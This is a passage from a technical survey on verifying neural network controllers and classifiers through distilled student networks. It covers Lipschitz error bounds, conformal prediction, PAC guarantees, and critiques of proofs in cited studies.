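Let eₖ be the distance between xₖ and zₖ. At the teacher's state xₖ, switching from t to s changes the control by at most ε, and so changes the next state by at most L_u·ε, where L_u bounds how fast the next state changes with the control. Moving from xₖ to zₖ with the student in control then changes the next state by at most L·eₖ, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the student's closed loop. Therefore

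eₖ₊₁ ≤ L·eₖ + L_u·ε,

and, by the accumulation formula given earlier for controllers, after n steps

eₙ ≤ L_u·ε·(1 + L + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

If L is below 1, the distance never exceeds L_u·ε/(1 − L). If L = 1, the bound grows linearly with the number of steps, and if L is above 1, it grows exponentially.

Suppose the tanh teacher controls the plant xₖ₊₁ = 1.1xₖ − 0.5uₖ, and the state starts between −1 and 1. The student outputs u = x on this range, so under its control the state shrinks by a factor of 0.6 at each step. Here L = 0.6 and L_u = 0.5, so the discrepancy adds at most 0.119 per step and at most 0.298 in total. The teacher's state after n steps is therefore no farther from zero than

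0.6ⁿ + 0.298·(1 − 0.6ⁿ).

This never exceeds 1, which proves that the teacher keeps the state within the original range. It also proves that the state ends up within about 0.298 of zero, but not that it settles at zero.

The developer can tighten the bound by recomputing ε as the range of states shrinks. After three steps the state is within 0.45 of zero. For states within 0.5 of zero, the two controllers differ by at most 0.038, which lowers the final bound to 0.047. Repeating this brings the bound as close to zero as required. This works because the student matches the teacher exactly at zero and has the same slope there. If the student had a constant error near zero, the bound would stay above zero however many times ε was recomputed.

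In loops with L above 1, the same error can cause a much larger deviation. Alsmeier and colleagues give the example of a tanh network that imitates a predictive controller for a drone's vertical motion. The permitted error is 3 newtons, or 5 per cent of the thrust range. With L = 1.05 and L_u = 0.05, the possible deviation reaches 9.41 after 29 steps, or about a second and a half. To allow for it, the controller has to plan within an altitude range that is 31 per cent smaller and a speed range that is 37 per cent smaller. These figures assume that nothing corrects the error along the way. Feedback can lower L, and Alsmeier and colleagues note that a suitable feedback design could slow or stop the growth.

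### The cruise-control study

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang and Shao, 2023) applies the disturbance method to a car that follows another car. The lead car brakes, and the following car must stay behind it by at least 10 metres plus the distance it would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed. The teacher has five layers of 20 ReLUs. The student has two layers of 5 units, and the paper doesn't state their activation.

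The controller acts every 0.01 seconds, so the three seconds they verified contain 300 steps. At each step, their program computes the student's possible outputs, enlarges this set to allow for the difference between the networks, and then computes all the states the cars could reach before the next step. This can give tighter results than the Lipschitz formula, because the program tracks the states instead of multiplying by a single worst-case factor. The computation took 12.4 seconds with the original controller and 1.1 seconds with the student.

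The worst-case discrepancy, ρ, was 1.0234. That is large for this task, at about half the braking command that the test gives the lead car. If an acceleration error of this size lasted for the full three seconds, with no correction from the controller, it would change the following car's speed by about 2.6 metres per second and its position by about 3.3 metres. The cars start at least 83 metres apart and the required distance is about 52 metres, so the test has plenty of room for this error. A student this inaccurate would be useless for proving that the car keeps its distance to within a metre.

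The published proof contains a mistake. Xiang and Shao define ρ as the largest distance between the two networks' outputs for the same input, but their Proposition 1 enlarges the student's output set by ρ/2, when the correct radius is ρ. For example, if the student always outputs 0 and the teacher always outputs ρ, the enlarged set contains only values between −ρ/2 and ρ/2, so the teacher's output lies outside it.

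A radius of ρ/2 would be right if ρ were the full width of the error's range and that range were centred on zero. If t − s always lies between 0 and ρ, for example, adding ρ/2 to the student's output halves the worst-case discrepancy. A similar shift works for the tanh student on inputs x ≥ 0, where subtracting 0.119 from its output reduces ε from 0.238 to 0.119.

The program uses the radius from Proposition 1, so it allows for an error of 0.51 instead of 1.02. The published set therefore isn't guaranteed to contain every state the original system can reach. After three seconds, the missing 0.51 could shift the following car by about 1.7 metres and the required distance by about 1.8 metres. The cars start far enough apart that correcting the radius probably wouldn't make the system appear unsafe. The correction should also have little effect on computing time, because the program would do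 the same operations with a larger number.

The teacher's states must also stay inside the region for which the developer computed ρ. The program can check this at every step. If the set of possible states extends beyond the region, the developer has to compute a new ρ for a larger region or stop there.

### When one ε pays for itself

The cruise-control study used one value of ρ for all 300 steps. Xiang and Shao describe computing it as a one-time task but don't report how long it took. If it took a minute, the student would save time overall only after six runs with different starting positions or braking patterns, since each run saves about 11 seconds.

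The same calculation applies to a list of properties. Using the student saves time once

number of properties × average saving per property > time to compute ε.

The average saving has to include the properties the student leaves undecided, because the developer must still verify them on the teacher. In the ACAS Xu test, verifying a teacher took an average of 83 seconds, and using the student saved 16 seconds on average. If computing ε takes as long as verifying the teacher once, the developer needs at least six similar properties to save time overall. Sending only the properties with large margins to the student would increase the average saving, but the developer rarely knows the margins in advance.

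All six properties would have to concern inputs in the region for which ε holds. The same ε is valid on any smaller region inside that one, and Ladner and Althoff's reduced networks also remain valid on smaller regions. Ladner and Althoff suggest reusing one reduced controller for the later steps of a quadrotor's flight, once the quadrotor has almost stopped. A larger region allows more reuse, but it takes longer to analyse and usually gives a larger ε, which leaves more properties undecided.

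Establishing ε can take a lot of computation even for a small controller. Alsmeier and colleagues obtained a bound of 0.05 on the difference between a predictive controller and a GELU network for a chemical reactor with four state variables. Their method combines Lipschitz constants with dense sampling, and it needed 6.4 million evaluations of the predictive controller. At their reported average of 21 milliseconds per evaluation, this would take about 37 hours on a single processor thread. The bound also relies on a Lipschitz constant for the predictive controller that they estimated from 10,000 points and didn't prove.

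A neural teacher would be faster to sample. Alsmeier and colleagues' GELU network takes 0.6 milliseconds per evaluation, so 6.4 million evaluations would take about an hour. An hour of sampling could be worthwhile for a smooth controller with a few inputs if engineers want to check hundreds of properties or long runs from many starting states. Dense sampling remains infeasible for a teacher that takes images.

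## Statistical guarantees when the difference cannot be bounded

No exact formula gives the image a camera will produce in each state, so a developer can't compute a sound ε for a teacher that reads camera images. The developer can instead run the teacher and student from randomly chosen starting states, measure how far apart they end up, and accept a bound that holds with a stated probability.

### Students that read the state instead of the image

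*Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) tests this on three simulated systems: an inverted pendulum, a car climbing a hill, and a cart balancing a pole. Each teacher is a convolutional ReLU network that receives an image of the system and its velocity. Each student has two layers of 20 units with sigmoid and tanh activations, and receives the state directly, such as the pendulum's angle and angular velocity. The students were trained with Fan and colleagues' two-objective method, which also keeps their Lipschitz constants low.

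The experiment therefore distills a ReLU teacher into smooth students, the reverse of the usual aim. To verify the students, Geng and colleagues used POLAR, a tool that encloses a network's output in polynomials with error bands and then computes the states the machine can reach. POLAR overestimates this set of states, so a proof can fail only because the bands are too wide. The same method could be used with a smooth teacher and a ReLU student, because POLAR also accepts ReLU networks and the statistical step doesn't depend on the activations.

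The method assumes that each state always produces the same image. The developer needs matching pairs of states and images, for example from a test track with position sensors, but doesn't need a model of the camera.

### Conformal prediction with sixty runs

Conformal prediction uses a sample of past errors to bound the next one. For each region of starting states, Geng and colleagues drew 60 starts at random. From each start they ran the machine once under the teacher and once under the student, and recorded the largest distance between the two runs at any time step. They then sorted the errors from smallest to largest and chose the one with rank

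r = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where k is the number of starts and α is the permitted probability of failure. With k = 60 and α = 0.05, the product is 57.95, so r = 58. The bound is the 58th smallest error.

Suppose we add one more random start. If all 61 starts come independently from the same distribution, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 61. It exceeds the bound only if it ranks 59th, 60th or 61st, which has a probability of 3/61, or 4.9 per cent. The argument requires no assumptions about the networks or the shape of the error distribution. With fewer than 19 starts, the formula gives a rank above k, so there is no finite bound.

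The 4.9 per cent is an average over all the sets of 60 starts that the developer might have drawn. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) explains that the share of new starts the bound covers varies from set to set, following a beta distribution. Here the share averages 95.1 per cent, but it has a 42 per cent chance of being below 95 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of being below 90 per cent.

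Geng and colleagues apply the bound in two ways. One is the trajectory method, which enlarges each of the student's reachable sets by the bound on the distance between the student's and teacher's runs. If the student's pendulum ends at an angle between 0.10 and 0.30 and the bound is 0.02, the teacher's range is 0.08 to 0.32.

The action method instead bounds the difference between the two controllers' outputs. At every step, it widens the range of the student's outputs by this bound before computing the next states, as Xiang and Shao did with a worst-case discrepancy. This usually gives larger reachable sets because it allows for an error in the most harmful direction at every step, whereas the trajectory error already includes any correction through feedback.

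### Results on the three machines

The pendulum had to be within a target range of angles after 30 steps, the car past a certain position after 60, and the cart and pole within set limits after 20. Geng and colleagues divided the starting states into small cells, about 40,000 for the pendulum, and checked each one. They counted a cell as truly safe if ten simulated runs of the teacher, from random starts in the cell, all reached the target.

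In the table, recall is the percentage of truly safe cells that the method declared safe. Precision is the percentage of cells declared safe that were truly safe. "Several" means ten students for the car and four for each of the other machines, each trained on its own part of the starting set. "No student" means conformal prediction applied directly to the teacher.

| Machine | Measure | No student | Trajectory, one student | Trajectory, several | Action, one student | Action, several |
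|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Recall | 65.6 | 46.6 | 79.4 | 6.0 | 40.5 |
| Pendulum | Precision | 99.98 | 98.80 | 99.85 | 100 | 99.97 |
| Car | Recall | 46.9 | 72.2 | 72.1 | 10.5 | 26.6 |
| Car | Precision | 99.16 | 96.21 | 97.93 | 99.99 | 100 |
| Cart and pole | Recall | 67.0 | 72.3 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 72.4 |
| Cart and pole | Precision | 100 | 99.99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With several students, the trajectory method found more of the safe cells than conformal prediction alone on all three machines. The action method did worse than conformal prediction alone on the pendulum and the car. A single student couldn't match the teacher's outputs closely enough across the whole starting set, so the bound on the action error was large.

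Geng and colleagues also added noise to the state before generating each image, to test the assumption that a state always produces the same image. At the higher of the two noise levels they tabulate, the recall of the trajectory method with several students fell to 52.7 per cent for the pendulum, 41.9 for the car and 62.5 for the cart and pole. Precision stayed above 97 per cent.

### From one random start to every start

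The sampling supports the claim that, with a probability of at least 95 per cent, the teacher's run from one new start drawn at random from the region stays inside the enlarged sets. This covers all the steps of the run at once, because each recorded error is the largest over a whole run. In their theorems, Geng and colleagues make the stronger claim that, with 95 per cent probability, the enlarged sets contain the teacher's entire reachable set, which includes the runs from every start in the region.

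In the appendix proof for the trajectory method, the step from the first claim to the second is a single sentence, which states that if the differences between runs satisfy the confidence level, the set of all runs does too. This doesn't follow. Suppose the student's error is 0.01 for 99 per cent of starts and 1 for the rest. The bound, which is the 58th smallest of the 60 sampled errors, is 1 only if at least three starts come from the bad 1 per cent, which has a probability of 2.2 per cent. Otherwise it is 0.01. The claim about a random start is still true, but if the bad runs leave the enlarged sets, the claim about the whole reachable set holds only about 2 per cent of the time.

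The experiments show the same problem. By another theorem, there is at least a 95 per cent probability that all the cells declared safe are truly safe. But in seven of the twelve experiments with students, precision was below 100 per cent, which means that at least one cell declared safe contained a start from which the teacher missed the target. If the theorem held, this would happen in fewer than one of the twelve on average. The experiments aren't independent, because they share teachers and test cells, but the gap is large.

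Geng and colleagues also interpret α = 0.05 as guaranteeing a precision of at least 95 per cent. All their experiments reached that level, but conformal prediction doesn't guarantee it.

### Many regions and repeated training

For the pendulum, Geng and colleagues computed a separate error bound for each of 64 squares of starting states. Each square contains 625 of the cells they verified, so a bound that covers 95 per cent of a square can fail on 31 entire cells. Such a bound supports only the claim that at most about 5 per cent of the square's starting states both lie in a cell declared safe and miss the target. If the cells declared safe make up a tenth of the square, up to about half of the starting states in them could miss the target.

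The proof for several regions has another gap. It uses the probability that the claim holds in at least one region, but the theorem requires the claim to hold in all of them. If the claim had an independent 95 per cent chance of holding in each of 64 regions, it would have a 3.8 per cent chance of holding in all of them.

Choosing regions by their results also weakens the guarantee. Suppose the student is badly wrong on 10 per cent of the starts in every region. In 5.3 per cent of regions, the 60 sampled starts will include at most two of these, so the error bound will be small and the region may pass. If all these regions pass, the developer will declare about one region in 19 safe, although the bound covers only 90 per cent of the starts in each.

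Repeated retraining makes it more likely that a bad student will pass. When a region's error bound is too large, Geng and colleagues' program splits the region, trains new students and computes new bounds. It draws new starts each time, so it doesn't test a student on the runs used to train it. But if every new student is wrong on 10 per cent of starts, each attempt has a 5.3 per cent chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of 20 attempts passes is 66 per cent. To avoid this, the developer can finish training, draw one final set of starts and accept the resulting bound, even if it is too large to prove anything.

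Another remedy is to use more starts and take the largest error as the bound. With n starts, the probability that this bound covers less than 95 per cent of the region is at most 0.95ⁿ. The table shows how many starts each region needs.

| Guarantee | Starts per region |
|---|---|
| Covers a new random start with 95% probability, averaged over the sets drawn | 19 |
| Covers at least 95% of one region, with 99% confidence | 90 |
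| The same for all 64 pendulum regions at once | 171 |
| The same for 64 regions and 20 rounds of retraining | 230 |

These numbers are modest, but no number of random starts can guarantee coverage of the whole region without assumptions about what happens between them. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, assume that the starting set has no thin spikes and that the system's rate of change has a Lipschitz constant L. To recover the reachable set at time T to within a distance r, the number of runs then has to grow roughly in proportion to

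(R·e^(LT)/r)ⁿ,

where n is the number of state variables and R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set. With LT = 1, R/r = 20 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, their lower bound for the hardest systems is about 850 runs for two state variables and 630,000 for four. Choosing the starts adaptively reduced the number in their experiments but didn't remove the growth with dimension.

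### Simulating the teacher without a student

If the guarantee only needs to cover a random start, the developer can test the teacher directly and doesn't need a student. Suppose the teacher reaches the target from all 60 new random starts. If its failure rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)⁶⁰, so the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 4.9 per cent. Dietrich and colleagues call this the holdout method.

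They also show that a conformal bound adapted to use the observed number of failures is always looser than the holdout bound. In this example, the adapted bound would be 11.2 per cent. The adaptation is necessary because α has to be fixed before the developer sees the data.

The student still provides a map of which starting states appear safe, which a success rate doesn't. The recall figures suggest that this map can be more complete than one made by conformal prediction alone.

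Several later methods also combine a learned model with conformal prediction, with a more explicit account of what is random. *PCA-DDReach* (2025) describes a method that trains a ReLU network to predict an entire run from its starting state, computes the network's reachable set and enlarges that set by a conformal error bound. The guarantee applies to a run from a randomly drawn starting state. An exact tool could in principle analyse the trained network because it is a ReLU network.

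*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) also includes the random start in its probability. It considers covering a whole run either by dividing α among the time steps or by bounding the run as a unit. For a run of 30 steps with α = 0.05, a finite bound would need at least 599 runs if α is divided, compared with 19 if the run is bounded as a unit.

*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) points out that the distribution covered by any such guarantee depends on both the starting states and the controller used to gather the runs. A developer who later retrains the teacher therefore has to repeat the calibration.

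A learned model can also lack a guarantee that the original method had. *Transformer-Enhanced Data-Driven Output Reachability with Conformal Coverage Guarantees* (2026) uses a transformer to predict reachable sets. The sets computed by the underlying algorithm provably contain every possible output, but this proof doesn't extend to the transformer's predictions, and conformal calibration provides only a probabilistic guarantee.

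In these methods, a student mainly helps by making the bounds tighter. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) compares two ways of bounding the outputs of a ReLU network with 784 inputs and 60 hidden layers. Enlarging a surrogate's reachable set by its conformal error gave a more accurate bound than applying conformal prediction directly to the outputs, with the same probabilistic guarantee.

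### From a robust student to a robust teacher

Statistical transfer has also been proposed for classifiers. The aim is global robustness, which means that whenever the network classifies an input with confidence (the probability it gives to its chosen class) of at least κ, the class must stay the same within a radius ρ. Without the confidence condition, only a classifier that always gives the same answer could pass, because any other has inputs right next to a class boundary.

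In *Distillation based Robustness Verification with PAC Guarantees*, Indri, Blohm and colleagues (2024) propose verifying the student's global robustness and transferring the result to the teacher. They train the student by gradient matching and derive how many samples the distillation needs. The guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning it allows a small fraction of exceptions and a small chance that the sample was misleading.

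The approach assumes that a verifier can prove the student globally robust. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) reports that formal methods for this can handle only networks with a few hundred parameters. The pendulum students have about 500 parameters, but a classifier for MNIST images needs 784 weights for each unit in its first layer. Gradient matching is also reliable only where both networks are close to linear.

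The student also has to be confident wherever the teacher is. If κ = 0.9 and the teacher's confidence on an input is 0.92 but the student's is 0.88, the proof about the student doesn't cover that input. Vengertsev and Sherman (2024), in *Confidence Preservation Property in Knowledge Distillation Abstractions*, tested how well distillation preserves confidence. Their teacher was the language model BERT (12 layers, 109 million parameters), and their students were versions of TinyBERT with six layers (67 million parameters) and four layers (14.5 million). These models all normally use GELU, so the experiment tests the effect of reducing size, not of changing the activation.

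For each text, Vengertsev and Sherman subtracted the teacher's confidence from the student's. They considered confidence preserved if the root mean square of these differences over the training texts was at most 0.05. For the three tasks on which the six-layer student failed, they adjusted the training settings and tried again. The last column gives the result on separate evaluation texts, after retuning for those three tasks.

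| Task | Four layers | Six layers | Six layers, retuned | Six layers, evaluation texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.055 | 0.026 | – | 0.046 |
| QQP (paraphrase) | 0.077 | 0.049 | – | 0.055 |
| QNLI (inference) | 0.065 | 0.049 | – | 0.079 |
| RTE (inference) | 0.109 | 0.062 | 0.050 | 0.084 |
| MRPC (similarity) | 0.054 | 0.066 | 0.047 | 0.060 |
| CoLA (correctness) | 0.083 | 0.059 | 0.039 | 0.093 |

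The six-layer student initially met the limit on three of the six tasks, and the four-layer student on none. Retuning brought the six-layer student within the limit on the other three without a significant loss of accuracy. But on the evaluation texts, it met the limit on only one task. Vengertsev and Sherman tested on the training texts because a network's confidence is less reliable on unfamiliar inputs, but a guarantee about the teacher has to cover those inputs too.

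The measure is also only an average, and it excludes texts on which the two networks choose different classes, which are the most serious disagreements. *Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (2023) is closer to what a transfer requires because it compares the two networks' confidence in the area around each data point, and it includes certified methods for doing so.

### Sampling the large classifier directly

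Blohm and colleagues test the large network directly, without a student. They draw random inputs and record, for each one, the network's confidence and the distance to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. If no sampled input has both a confidence of at least κ and a distance below ρ, such inputs are probably rare.

If κ and ρ are fixed in advance, about 46,000 samples are enough to show, with 99 per cent confidence, that fewer than one input in 10,000 is a counterexample. Blohm and colleagues need 989,534 samples because they want the guarantee to hold for every κ and ρ at once, so that they can read off a safe radius for each confidence level afterwards. The sample count doesn't depend on the size of the network or its inputs, because the method reduces each input to two numbers.

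The guarantee is weaker for confident inputs when few inputs are confident. If 1 per cent of inputs reach the confidence level κ, an overall counterexample rate of one in 10,000 allows up to 1 per cent of those confident inputs to be counterexamples.

The strength of the guarantee also depends on how the distance is measured. Blohm and colleagues mostly measured it with an attack, so the guarantee covers only the counterexamples that the attack can find. They also used auto_LiRPA, a sound bounding tool that never overstates the safe distance. With that tool they drew only 31,635 samples and accepted a failure rate of up to 5 per cent among confident inputs.

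The tested networks had 39,000 to 9.5 million parameters. The smallest uses ReLUs, as do the standard forms of the others. The average time per run ranged from 12 seconds to about five hours. In 211 of 230 runs, the results on separate test images were consistent with the guarantee.

The guarantee assumes that the samples come from the same distribution as the inputs the network will meet in use. Blohm and colleagues instead added random noise to a limited set of validation images. They prove that if the two distributions differ by at most Λ in the probability of any event, the failure rate p/q rises to

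(p + Λ)/(q − Λ),

where p is the bound on counterexamples among all inputs and q is the minimum share of confident inputs. With p = 0.0001 and q = 0.01, a difference of only 0.001 raises the bound from 1 to 12 per cent, and a difference of 0.01 removes it entirely. Λ is very hard to measure for images. The test results suggest that the mismatch did little harm in these experiments, but they don't establish a value for Λ.

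Direct sampling doesn't depend on the activation function. For a tanh or GELU classifier, a bounding method for smooth networks, such as the one in GenBaB, could supply sound distances. The developer would then have a statistical guarantee about the teacher itself, without having to show that a student resembles it. Distilling a classifier into a student is therefore worthwhile only if checking the teacher around each sampled input takes too much computation.
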